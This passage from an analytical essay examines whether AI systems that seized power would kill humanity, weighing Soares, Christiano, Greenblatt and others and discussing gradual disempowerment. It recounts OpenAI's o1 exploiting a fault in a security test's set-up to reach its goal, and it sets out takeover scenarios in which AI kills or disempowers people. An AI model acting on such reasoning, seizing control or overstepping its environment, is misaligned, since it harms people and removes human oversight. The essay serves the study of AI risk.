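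Lowenstein also notes that the decline came long after some people in the nineteenth century predicted that railways would make horses obsolete. Railways took over long journeys, but they increased traffic so much that new demand for horses on short journeys more than replaced the lost work. The number of horses kept rising until about 1920, when Lowenstein says machines could do almost everything a horse could. So the fact that new technology has usually created more work for people is weak evidence about a technology that could do all their work.

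Horse numbers have since recovered somewhat. Kilby reports an American Horse Council Foundation estimate of 9.2 million for 2003, and the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* of 2023 gives 6.65 million, about a quarter of the 1915 peak. Both estimates are uncertain. The Council is a lobbying organisation, and larger numbers make it look more important. The government's farm census counted only 3.75 million horses, mules and donkeys in 2002, but it left out most people who keep a horse or two at home.

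Either way, most of these horses do no traditional work. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) says that people now use them mostly for sport, recreation and therapy, and attributes this partly to "how horses tug at the human heart". Registrations of Thoroughbred foals, which are bred for racing, rose from about 2,000 a year in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, while mules, which people had kept for work, declined.

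This supports Soares's claim that the surviving horses are alive because some people like having them around. In the inequality, U collapsed for most horses, and K kept a minority alive. The American figures therefore understate how far the population would have fallen under full indifference. But the horses did not go extinct, and even an owner with no affection for them would have kept the few that were still useful.

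### Ants and the prospect of trade

Perhaps people would stay useful to an AI and could trade with it. The usual retort is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that humans would gain a lot from such trade if the two could communicate. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, carry glue to cracks in hard-to-reach places, or leave the house when asked. Soares wrote his post partly in response to Grace's piece.

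She also estimates what it would cost to pay ants to clean. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar, so she guesses that $5 would attract them. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small animal's carcass, which is more than the roughly 50 grams of crumbs she thinks might fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants could therefore keep it clean for about $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States cost around $35 an hour.

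People can't make this bargain with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want, and ants may lack the memory to keep a promise. An AI could talk to people, and Grace thinks that even a very simple deal, such as "go over there and we won't kill you", would benefit both sides. She concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people can at some point, but notes that they might become very powerful first. People might then still be useful in various minor ways for a while after losing power, as in Bales's middle range.

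Soares considers what happens after that. He writes that a sufficiently capable AI takes people apart once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that works without payment. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say in the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

The principle of comparative advantage gives a reason to doubt that this ends trade. The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce either 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one design or one repair. For each repair, the AI gives up 10 designs, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person 5 designs for each repair, both gain, because the AI gives up 5 fewer designs than if it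 did the repair itself and the person gets 4 more than they could have made in that time. Both can still gain from trade however much better the AI becomes, as long as it gives up more designs per repair than the person does.

But the calculation leaves out the resources needed to keep the person alive. In the example, the AI saves 5 designs an hour by trading. If it could get 50 designs an hour from computers built on the land that feeds the person, it would lose by keeping the person alive. Comparative advantage shows that U is greater than zero, but Soares's argument holds as long as B is greater than C + U. Yudkowsky gives a historical example in the same essay on sunlight. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land may have been worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners' labour could produce.

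Ricardo's theory also assumes that each party can walk away. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this by changing his example of trade between England and Portugal. If the dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still have reason to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but the welfare of the Portuguese would depend on his preferences. Before the conquest they could have refused to trade and lived off their own produce, but now refusing would mean death. People under an AI with full power would be in the same position as the conquered Portuguese, so their ability to trade would not protect them once the AI had a better use for the resources they lived on.

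### How much the argument proves

If Soares's assumptions hold, losing control of AI would almost certainly lead to mass death. The two sides of the debate therefore disagree less than they seem to. Like Minsky and Yudkowsky, they agree about who would hold the power, and if both also accept that the AI is fully indifferent and always has a use for more resources, they have little left to argue about. Anyone who thinks people would probably survive has to reject one of the assumptions.

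One candidate is the assumption about resources, which Soares mentions only in passing. It amounts to assuming that the AI has what Bales calls broad goals. An AI with narrow goals would have no use for the Sun.

The assumption of full power is also open to doubt. Some readers of the post objected that there might be many AIs, rather than a single one in charge of the world. Another reader answered that several AIs could agree to divide everything among themselves and leave people out of the negotiations. Another objection was that taking matter apart atom by atom may never be practical. That would weaken the claim about human bodies but not the claim about heat, which requires only a very large number of factories.

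Even a fully indifferent AI with full power might have a use for living people that Soares's examples overlook. It might want to study them, or expect another powerful party to reward it for keeping them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store records of human brains to sell to aliens, but says that people who ask why AI would kill them are not usually thinking of this.

The largest gap in the argument is its assumption that the AI would be indifferent to people. Soares says the post does not argue for this, and he added a note at the top saying so after several readers, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, objected that even very slight concern for people could outweigh such small gains. To support the assumption, he refers readers to two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The fragility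 of value is the idea that a future shaped by almost-correct human values could still lose nearly everything people care about. The first shows at most that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, and the second concerns how good the future would be, not whether anyone survives. Soares also believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as giving it the right goals altogether. That may be true of care that developers try to instil, but an AI that learned from human writing might also pick up a little concern for people that nobody planned.

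## How much care would keep people alive, and how many would die

A fully indifferent AI with full power and a use for more resources would almost certainly kill people, but a slight concern for them might change that. In the inequality B > C + U + K, that concern (K) only has to be at least as large as what the AI would still gain by killing people after subtracting the effort (C) and their usefulness (U). Soares's critics think this gain is tiny compared with everything an AI in power would own. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, addressed the disagreement in his 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* by estimating how many people would die.

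### The cost of sparing people

Paul Christiano, replying to Soares in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing people. Nearly all of that gain would come from avoiding delay. An AI that built industry as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano thought that keeping Earth livable would slow it down by something closer to a month than a year. He added that on MIRI's view of how fast AI would develop, the delay would be hours or days, so sparing people would take an even smaller share of its resources.

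A month's delay matters so little because distant galaxies pass out of an AI's reach slowly, over billions of years. If an AI lost access to them at an even rate over ten billion years, it would lose roughly one part in 120 billion of them each month, which lies between Christiano's two figures.

He thought the other gains on Soares's list were smaller. He called the speed-up from burning the biosphere a rounding error compared with the delay. A very powerful AI would also need few resources to guard against people. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion.

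People need little energy to live, too. Yudkowsky notes in his essay on sunlight that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which makes the share

8 × 10¹¹ / 3.8 × 10²⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

or two parts in a million billion. That leaves out the energy lost in growing food, and everything people do besides staying alive. But even the 20 terawatts that civilisation now uses come to only about one part in 19 trillion.

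To show how small a trillionth is, Christiano converted it into money. The world produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth is $100 a year for all of humanity, and a billionth is $100,000. He pointed out that most societies would spend far more than $100 a year on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expected an advanced AI's preferences to be as messy as people's are, and found it hard to see how anyone could be confident that it would have no feelings either way about the civilisation that created it. He could imagine putting the chance that it cared a little as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent.

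The comparison conveys the size of the sum well, but it generalises from people, the only minds at this level that Christiano had as examples. Gorillas also complicate it, because people spend far more than $100 a year on them and most gorilla populations have declined anyway. Sparing gorillas costs much more than a trillionth of what people have, since it requires whole forests and many rangers. So Christiano's case depends less on AI being as kind as people than on AI being so much richer that the same slight kindness would achieve more.

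He also said that a tiny preference could decide the matter in either direction, since an AI might slightly prefer people dead. But an AI that wants all the resources it can get would kill people even if it were indifferent to them, so a slight liking for people might save them, while a slight dislike would change nothing. Dislike would matter more if the AI had modest goals and would otherwise have left people alone.

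### Why cheapness is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on sunlight answers people who think the size of the solar system is enough to protect Earth. Its main figure is easy to check. Sunlight spreads out in all directions, so at Earth's distance d it covers a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc of area πr². Its share is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

With r = 6.4 million metres and d = 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 parts in ten billion. This is within Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth, so the two men hardly disagree about the fraction needed to keep people alive.

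Yudkowsky compares this with $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune to show that being able to afford something easily doesn't make someone buy it. He adds that even if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things until his money ran out, he would be very unlikely to pay for any particular one. His $170 billion would cover about 2.2 billion such gifts, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on. Likewise, an AI that indulged a great many small whims might never let sunlight through to Earth.

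This reply works well against the argument from size but less well against Christiano, who agrees that the AI would need to care. He claims that people would have a better chance than a random item of being among the things the AI cares about, because they built it and it learned from them. Yudkowsky writes that nobody can deliberately give an AI such care by machine learning, and he leaves the argument for this to another occasion.

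Yudkowsky also argues against the hope that an AI would use a few gigawatts and then stop. Companies want AI systems that solve hard problems, he says, so they train for persistence. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of secret text, but the program had failed to start. o1 found another fault in the test set-up, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the text. He says a company whose AI went off to the woods with a solar panel would count that as a failure and build another AI. He also argues that even a lazy AI might build energetic machines to serve it.

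In the o1 test, the model persisted at a task that people set, which doesn't show that an AI would want the whole output of the Sun. Yudkowsky argues more generally that if training gives an AI a hundred different goals, a bit more energy would probably always help with at least one of them. Christiano also starts from a messy mix of goals, and he expects at least one of them to concern people. Both could be right. An AI with one insatiable goal and a faint liking for people could build a shell around the Sun and leave a gap for Earth, since the gap would barely reduce the energy available for its main goal.

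### Caring about something almost like people

Soares partly agreed. In his answer to Christiano under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said it was moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expected the result to be an improved imitation, and he counted that as killing people. He compared this to humans who decide to preserve the environment. They might well remove the suffering of wild animals, or adjust nature to suit their tastes, and end up preserving something different from what they started with.

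A critic who commented on the Redwood Research post wrote that if some trace of developers' efforts to make an AI care about humans survived into its goals, it would usually lead the AI to run crude simulated humans who say "amazing work" around the clock. He put the chance of this at 99 per cent and said he had made the number up.

The outcome depends on what the AI cares about. If it wants humanlike things to exist, it could probably make ones it likes better than real people. If it wants the people who already exist to get what they want, replacing them would defeat the purpose, because they would object. Humans have both attitudes to animals. Breeders turned wolves into pugs, while the vets in the Virungas treat the gorillas that already live there. Neither Soares nor Christiano has evidence about which attitude an AI would be more likely to acquire. Soares said he couldn't confidently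 rule out a small future for humanity somewhere, perhaps on an asteroid that the AI had turned into a computer.

"Slight" care is also ambiguous. The same critic gives an example of an AI that he says would slow down its industry to spare people. It loses one unit of value for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 units for every star it uses, so killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. But suppose it could eventually reach a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each. If slowing down lost it a billionth of those stars, it would lose 100 trillion units, 12,500 times as much as it would lose by killing everyone. Even if slowing down lost it only a trillionth, that would be more than ten times as much, so on these numbers the AI would kill everyone rather than slow down.

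Care worth a fixed amount therefore protects people less as the AI's prospects grow. Christiano and Greenblatt need an AI that would give up a small share of whatever it has. Greenblatt describes care this way when he counts anything above a thousandth as a large amount. Such care is possible, because most people would refuse to kill a planet full of strangers for a distant galaxy. It is harder to say whether an AI is likely to care this way, and the fact that sparing people would take few of its resources can't settle that.

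### Impatience, races and neglect

Even an AI with the right kind of slight care might let people die. Redwood Research lists several ways this could happen, including impatience. A month's delay loses the AI a tiny amount only if it values the far future about as much as the present. If it valued next year's results 5 per cent less than this year's, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4 per cent of the total value, which is four million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt notes that impatience also makes takeover less likely, since an impatient AI gains less from a long struggle for power and has more reason to accept a deal with people.

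Races between AIs are the more serious problem. If several AIs are competing and can't agree to hold back, one that pauses to keep people alive falls behind. If industry doubles every ten days, as in the previous section's example, an AI that waited a month would miss three doublings and end up an eighth the size of a rival that hadn't waited. So a delay that would reduce the AIs' combined long-run resources by a billionth could make one of them lose the contest. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI at war with another might also seize resources that people need.

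Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI would more easily gain a decisive lead. This is a little awkward for his side. If he is right, the danger that Christiano rates highest mostly disappears, and a single AI that cared slightly about people would have no rival to hurry it. Even if he is wrong, the AIs could agree on a treaty that gave people a month's grace, provided at least one of them wanted that.

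An AI that cares a little about people might still neglect them. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do well at pursuing very minor priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work. Someone may sincerely wish that a distant village had a better well, be able to pay for it easily, and still never do so. An AI might be similar, because even a tiny goal takes some effort to pursue. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible but unlikely for AIs that are already managing an enormous industrial expansion, because they might be better able to handle small matters along the way.

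Even if slight care did prevail, the outcome for people could be rather bleak. Greenblatt guesses that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and scanning their brains to run them as computer programs, or uploads, might take only about a trillionth. So an AI that cared very little might choose shelters or uploads over preserving Earth.

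### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt asks what would happen if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He excludes cases where they got it through deals with people and then largely kept those deals. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them into someone very different without their informed consent, but not if they agree to become uploads. Extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but he gives the numbers clearly enough for a reader to reconstruct them.

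He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about 20 per cent likely that something such as impatience or a race would defeat it. The chance that a small motivation is there and is enough is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to 70 per cent. He also sees perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a large motivation, which would probably overcome most of the obstacles. That lowers the 20 per cent to about 15, and 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which helps people a little more. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, and within that a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

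From this he calculates expected deaths, the average share of people who die across all the cases. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points. The 10 per cent of cases where a high fraction of people die but some survive add about 7 more, which implies that about seven people in ten die in those cases. The other 75 per cent of cases, where fewer people die, add perhaps another 7. The total is 29, which he rounds to 30 per cent.

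The next route is an active wish to harm people. People feature heavily in what AIs learn from, so training might leave an AI with strong preferences about them that happen to be terrible for them, such as a wish to remake them. An AI could also harm people to carry out a threat against somebody who cares about them. Greenblatt thinks both are unlikely, partly because an AI that thought over its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. He gives this route an 8 per cent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction.

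An AI might kill large numbers of people during the takeover itself, either to make success more likely or to help it keep power afterwards, and failed attempts could also kill many. This danger is greater with weaker AIs, as in Bales's middle range, because people would pose more of a threat to them. But an AI that needed human allies for a while would have a reason to kill fewer. Greenblatt thinks the takeover could kill anywhere from almost nobody to a majority of people. Assuming that expansion does not cause extinction, he guesses that the takeover kills 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

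Adding the three chances of extinction gives

15% + 4% + 5% = 24%

or about 25 per cent. Treating them as independent, so as not to count the same worlds twice, would give 22 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases he thinks about 35 per cent of people die, so the expected share of people dead is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

or about half.

He does not explain the 35 per cent, but it is close to what his other numbers imply. In cases without extinction, they imply that expansion kills about 16 per cent of people on average and the takeover about 21 per cent. If the active wish to harm too kills seven in ten when it stops short of extinction, it adds perhaps 3 per cent. The chance of surviving all three is then 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97 = 0.64, so about 36 per cent of people die.

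An expected loss of half of humanity could mean that half of people are sure to die, or that there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies. The likelihood claim, that mass death is less likely than not once people have lost control, therefore depends on how the deaths are spread across the possible outcomes. In a comment under Soares's post, Greenblatt put the chance that a takeover kills more than half of people at perhaps 40 per cent. If mass death means the death of more than half of people, the claim is narrowly true on his numbers. He had first given a 50 per cent chance that more than 99 per cent of people would die, and then cut it to about 20 per cent, which suggests that such figures are not firm.

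### A much lower chance of care

The most important input is the 85 per cent chance of slight care. Greenblatt says this care could arise because AIs themselves care about people, or because somebody else offers them something in return for keeping people alive.

An AI spreading through space might meet a distant alien civilisation that would give it something in return for living humans. Some philosophers also discuss acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had made a bargain. Greenblatt thinks a few such trading partners could be enough to keep people alive, because doing so would take so few resources. Soares is open to the idea of sales to aliens, but says that a theory of cooperation close to acausal trade has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it.

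The critic who commented on Redwood Research's post puts the chance of slight care from all sources together at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. He gives about 1 per cent to preferences from training, another 1 per cent to acausal trade with humans elsewhere who kept control of their AI, and 5 to 10 per cent to aliens. He argues that the aliens would have to be kind in a very specific way, minding the loss of humans so much that a trillion happy beings somewhere else could not make up for it.

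He puts 1 per cent on training because getting an AI to care about people in a way that survives its becoming superintelligent would require developers to succeed at a great deal, and if they had succeeded, there would probably have been no takeover. The estimate covers only worlds where a takeover happened, so those worlds should contain fewer caring AIs than one would otherwise expect. This is a good point, but it may prove less than he thinks. An AI would need to care a lot about people's wishes to give up the chance of ruling the world, but one that cared much less might still spare their lives, since that might take only a billionth of its resources.

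The table shows how the critic's figure changes the total, using the middle of his range, 12.5 per cent, and keeping Greenblatt's other inputs. Greenblatt says that industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AI had no motivation to spare people, and his 15 per cent chance of extinction from expansion matches his 15 per cent chance of no such motivation. On that reading, the critic's figure raises the chance of extinction from expansion to 87.5 per cent. The table combines the routes as if they were independent.

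| Given an AI takeover | Slight care 85% likely | Slight care 12.5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from industrial expansion | 15% | 87.5% |
| Extinction from an active wish to harm people | 4% | 4% |
| Extinction from the takeover itself | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction by any route | 22% | 89% |
| Average share who die if there is no extinction | 35% | 35% |
| Expected share of people dead | 50% | 93% |

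Across the critic's whole range, the chance of extinction is 86 to 91 per cent. But Greenblatt may think that expansion leaves survivors in some worlds even without any care. If so, one could keep his ratio of 15 extinctions to every 25 disasters, which would put the chance of extinction between 50 and 60 per cent and expected deaths above 80 per cent. On either reading, changing this one guess moves the answer most of the way from Greenblatt's position to Soares's. The other inputs matter far less. For example, doubling the chance of extinction from the takeover itself would raise Greenblatt's total by only about four percentage points.

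### Estimates from 2026

The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful than Greenblatt about the survival of the species. He gave his view in a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, an essay about people who give great weight to the far future. If AI disempowers humanity, he puts the chance that the species survives past 2100 at more than 50 per cent, and perhaps at 80 per cent or more. He calculates that all of current civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, which is close to the figure from energy use above. He says humanity could therefore survive if a tiny fraction of AIs cared a tiny amount. They might keep humans alive out of nostalgia, to keep promises they had made to win people over, or because they wanted to experiment on them.

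MacAskill's figure is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25 per cent for extinction, because it covers disempowerment in general. MacAskill believes that in most such cases people would feel fairly comfortable with what was happening. Those cases are probably safer than a violent takeover. Also, the survival of the species doesn't mean that most people would live or that the survivors would be treated well. An AI could kill 99 people in 100, and it might keep the rest to experiment on them.

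Linch, another commenter in the same discussion, mostly agreed with MacAskill but doubted that close to 35 per cent of people would die. After thinking through how a takeover would work, Linch found it more plausible that fewer than 5 per cent or more than 95 per cent would die.

John-Clark Levin developed this view in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt. He thinks people would fight back as the oceans boiled. Either they would win before the AI had a decisive advantage, or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low while they work, but deaths could rise very quickly once those systems failed. He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash that kills half the passengers.

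The crash comparison is loose, as Levin says, but his point about resistance shows a gap in Greenblatt's middle cases. For billions to die of industrial heat while billions live, the AI must care enough to have taken power without much killing, but too little to mind the deaths that follow. Greenblatt's shelters might explain such an outcome, if an AI had time to build them for only some people. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh losses measured in galaxies at all, since AI systems that defy people today often seem to have become irrational. That would make an AI's slight care for people a less reliable protection, though an irrational AI might also be less able to win.

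His figures are a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These are not conditional on a takeover. Given one, he says, expected deaths come to around 89 per cent. That number can be reproduced by assuming that takeovers happen only in the first two groups, and that half of people die on average in the second:

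(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) = 0.33 / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

But Levin's 89 per cent assumes that every takeover kills at least 1 per cent of people, which is part of what the dispute is about. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed nobody, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to 0.33 / 0.47, or about 70 per cent. With 30 such points, they would be just under 50 per cent. So Levin's figure is closer to Greenblatt's 50 per cent than it looks, and much of the gap may come from which worlds each counts as takeovers.

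Levin's route to extinction also requires more than humans losing a war. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs a separate explanation from disaster. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, so an account of how everyone dies must show why rescue, adaptation and survival in remote areas would all fail. They decline to give a probability. It is hardest to show that all three would fail in a takeover that relies on one sudden blow, such as a pandemic, which fits Greenblatt's guess that the takeover itself would kill many people but seldom everyone. It is easier to show if an AI hunts down the survivors, or if industry makes the whole planet too hot to live on.

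Christiano still thinks mass death is a serious possibility. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him telling an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during an AI takeover, or shortly afterwards if people could not keep their environment habitable. He described the same dangers, from conflict and industry, to Soares in 2023, though he gives no number in the Toronto quotation.

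Some of the starkest figures from 2026 cannot settle the disagreement, because they give the overall chance of extinction rather than the chance of extinction after a takeover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. If all of that risk came from takeovers, a 40 per cent chance of takeover combined with Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction after one would give 10 per cent. An 11 per cent chance of takeover combined with the 89 per cent chance of extinction that follows from his critic's doubts about slight care would give about the same.

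## Losing influence without a takeover: gradual disempowerment

Most of the estimates above concern AI systems that seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over their civilisation without any seizure. In this account, AI systems get better at one job after another, and people hand over the work because the machines do it better or more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people permanently without influence, even if AI systems never plot together or attack anybody.

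The process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover. In his review *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a summary by Benjamin Todd that gives a timescale of perhaps five to ten years. Mowshowitz thinks people could pass the point of no return even sooner. The mainstream press has since covered the idea, including CBS News in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), which quotes a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

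### Why institutions have served people

Governments, markets and cultures often treat people badly, but on the whole they give people much of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues ask what keeps them doing so. Part of the answer is that people vote and choose what to buy. The other part is that institutions need people to do the work, so they can't neglect people too badly without damaging themselves. This second part is easy to miss because institutions have always needed people.

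Companies need workers, and because workers spend their wages, companies also have a reason to make things people want. If AI does the work, people earn less in wages, and companies may sell more of what they make to other companies. A state needs taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who will obey orders. A government with AI in these roles can manage without most people's cooperation. Culture has also depended on people to make songs and stories and pass them on. AI systems can now write stories and keep people company, so ideas could spread widely even if they were bad for the people who heard them.

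This result can come about even if nobody wants it. Suppose one shipping company has human managers who take a day to set a price, while its rival has an AI that takes a second. The first company loses customers until it replaces its managers or closes. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments, cultural production and even social life, and they expect those who resist it to lose out to those who don't. Mowshowitz thinks the paper also assumes, without stating it, that owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own because stopping to consult a person is inefficient.

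People might use one kind of influence to protect another, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs, but each loss of influence makes the next one more likely. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the laws they obtain let them replace more workers. A government that uses AI may also gain new influence over what people believe, which would make it harder for people to organise.

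### A state that no longer lives on wages

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that lives mainly on taxes on AI profits and so has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on companies. Then AI takes over most work and the economy grows. The state now raises $200 billion, but only $10 billion comes from wages and $190 billion from AI firms.

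Citizens want better hospitals, which would cost $5 billion a year. Workers who pay a tenth of the wage taxes threaten to strike until the hospitals improve.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Taxes on companies | $20 billion | $190 billion |
| Lost if a tenth of wage taxes stop | $8 billion (8%) | $1 billion (0.5%) |
| Lost if a tenth of company taxes move abroad | $2 billion (2%) | $19 billion (9.5%) |

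Before the change, a government that cared only about its budget would build the hospitals, because the strike would cost it more than the hospitals. Afterwards, it would save $4 billion by refusing. The hospitals now take 2.5 per cent of revenue instead of 5 per cent, so the state can more easily afford to spend money on its citizens, but it has less reason to. The companies' threat to leave has also become much more serious.

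States funded by oil are the nearest thing to a test of gradual disempowerment. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and services. But citizens of those two countries can't vote their rulers out, so these states are better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would become poor.

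Norway complicates the comparison, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Its example suggests that institutions can survive a change in where government revenue comes from if they are strong enough beforehand. This fits the paper's advice to pass taxes on AI before governments lose the incentive.

Mowshowitz thinks the link between taxes and representation matters less than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. In his view, ordinary people already have little influence, and they have it largely because they could strike, rebel, or not be there to do the work if a government pushed them too far. But these threats would weaken too, because a general strike achieves little if machines do nearly all the work, and a rebellion is less likely to succeed if the government doesn't depend on human soldiers who might change sides.

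### Handing decisions to whoever decides better

People could hand over decisions as well as work. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* argues that AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will leave most decisions to them wherever competence matters and then lose control of the future. The wiki page adds that AI systems could also use manipulation to take over decisions that nobody meant to give them. That premise brings back something close to plotting, but the argument doesn't need it.

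In its shorter list of arguments, AI Impacts compares people in this position to a child monarch, who has official power but can hardly use it in his own interests because his advisers are so much more competent. Henry VI, for example, became king of England in 1422, before he was a year old, and a council governed in his name. Henry grew up and took over the government, but people would have no such prospect if AI kept improving faster than they did.

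The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to help him. He has to hire someone to run it until he grows up, but he can't tell from interviews, trial periods or references which of the many applicants would look after him. Cotra uses the story to explain why it may be hard to train AI systems much smarter than their trainers. It also shows why the right to hire and fire may give little control, since the child has that right but can't use it well.

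People already use software that is far better than they are at particular tasks, and it hasn't disempowered them. A driver who follows a route planner still controls the journey, because the driver chose the destination and will notice on arriving somewhere else. Control may be harder to keep when AI writes a thirty-year plan for a country's economy, because people may be unable to tell whether the plan is working until it is too late to change it, and they may need AI to explain what "working" means.

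AI Impacts also suggests that people could track which AI systems are trustworthy and have them compete for users, much as they do with companies. This should help with services that people can judge for themselves. But competition also forces the shipping company to drop its human managers, so customers can get better service while fewer people are in charge of providing it.

### Losing control that nobody gains

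The monarch's advisers gain the power he can't use, but Chin and colleagues argue that control doesn't always pass from one party to another. They use "control" to mean the ability to achieve one's own goals, which several parties can lose at once. For example, AI makes fake evidence easy to produce, but checking it still takes a lot of work. If courts receive enough of it, judges become worse at finding out what happened, even though no machine has gained power over the court.

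They also discuss the payments company Klarna, which introduced an AI assistant for customer service in 2024. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while human staff took eleven. Klarna cut back on hiring, but the assistant then did badly on unusual cases, and the company had to start recruiting people again. Klarna had lost some of its ability to serve its customers without the assistant gaining anything.

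Klarna could recover because there were still people to hire. Humanity has no central body that could notice such a mistake and reverse it. Chin and colleagues say that humanity has instead relied on having many separate parts that tend to fail at different times and for different reasons. Widespread reliance on the same few AI systems weakens this protection. They cite a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' paid use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault in one company's models could therefore affect many organisations on the same day.

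The power-imbalance argument assumes that the more capable party decides what happens to both, but in these cases nobody may be deciding. This kind of loss also doesn't require superintelligence, since Klarna's assistant was far from it. However, the cases are small and mostly reversible. They show that delegation can reduce people's control, but not that the losses will add up to the loss of a civilisation.

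*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, suggests how everyday use might lead to a broader loss of human influence. It anticipates that people will face competition first from teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later from AI systems working alone. If these teams win because they are faster or more capable, but their work expresses different values from what people would have produced by themselves, then a growing share of important work will depart from human values. The study does not treat relying on an AI's advice as disempowering in itself, so the number of decisions people delegate would be a poor measure of how much influence they have lost.

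### Who would own the machines

People could still own companies even if they did no useful work. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that shareholders already know very little about what their companies do, and many chief executives don't understand most of it either, yet the companies still make money for their owners. The commenter therefore expected AI-run companies to return most of their surplus to human shareholders, who could spend it as they liked.

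This is a strong objection, but ownership protects people only if they own enough. Most people live mainly on wages, so they would need the state to give them shares or an income. The same reader wondered whether the paper described human disempowerment or a concentration of power among fewer people. If a thousand families owned everything and their AI systems obeyed them, billions of people would be powerless, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because some humans would still control civilisation.

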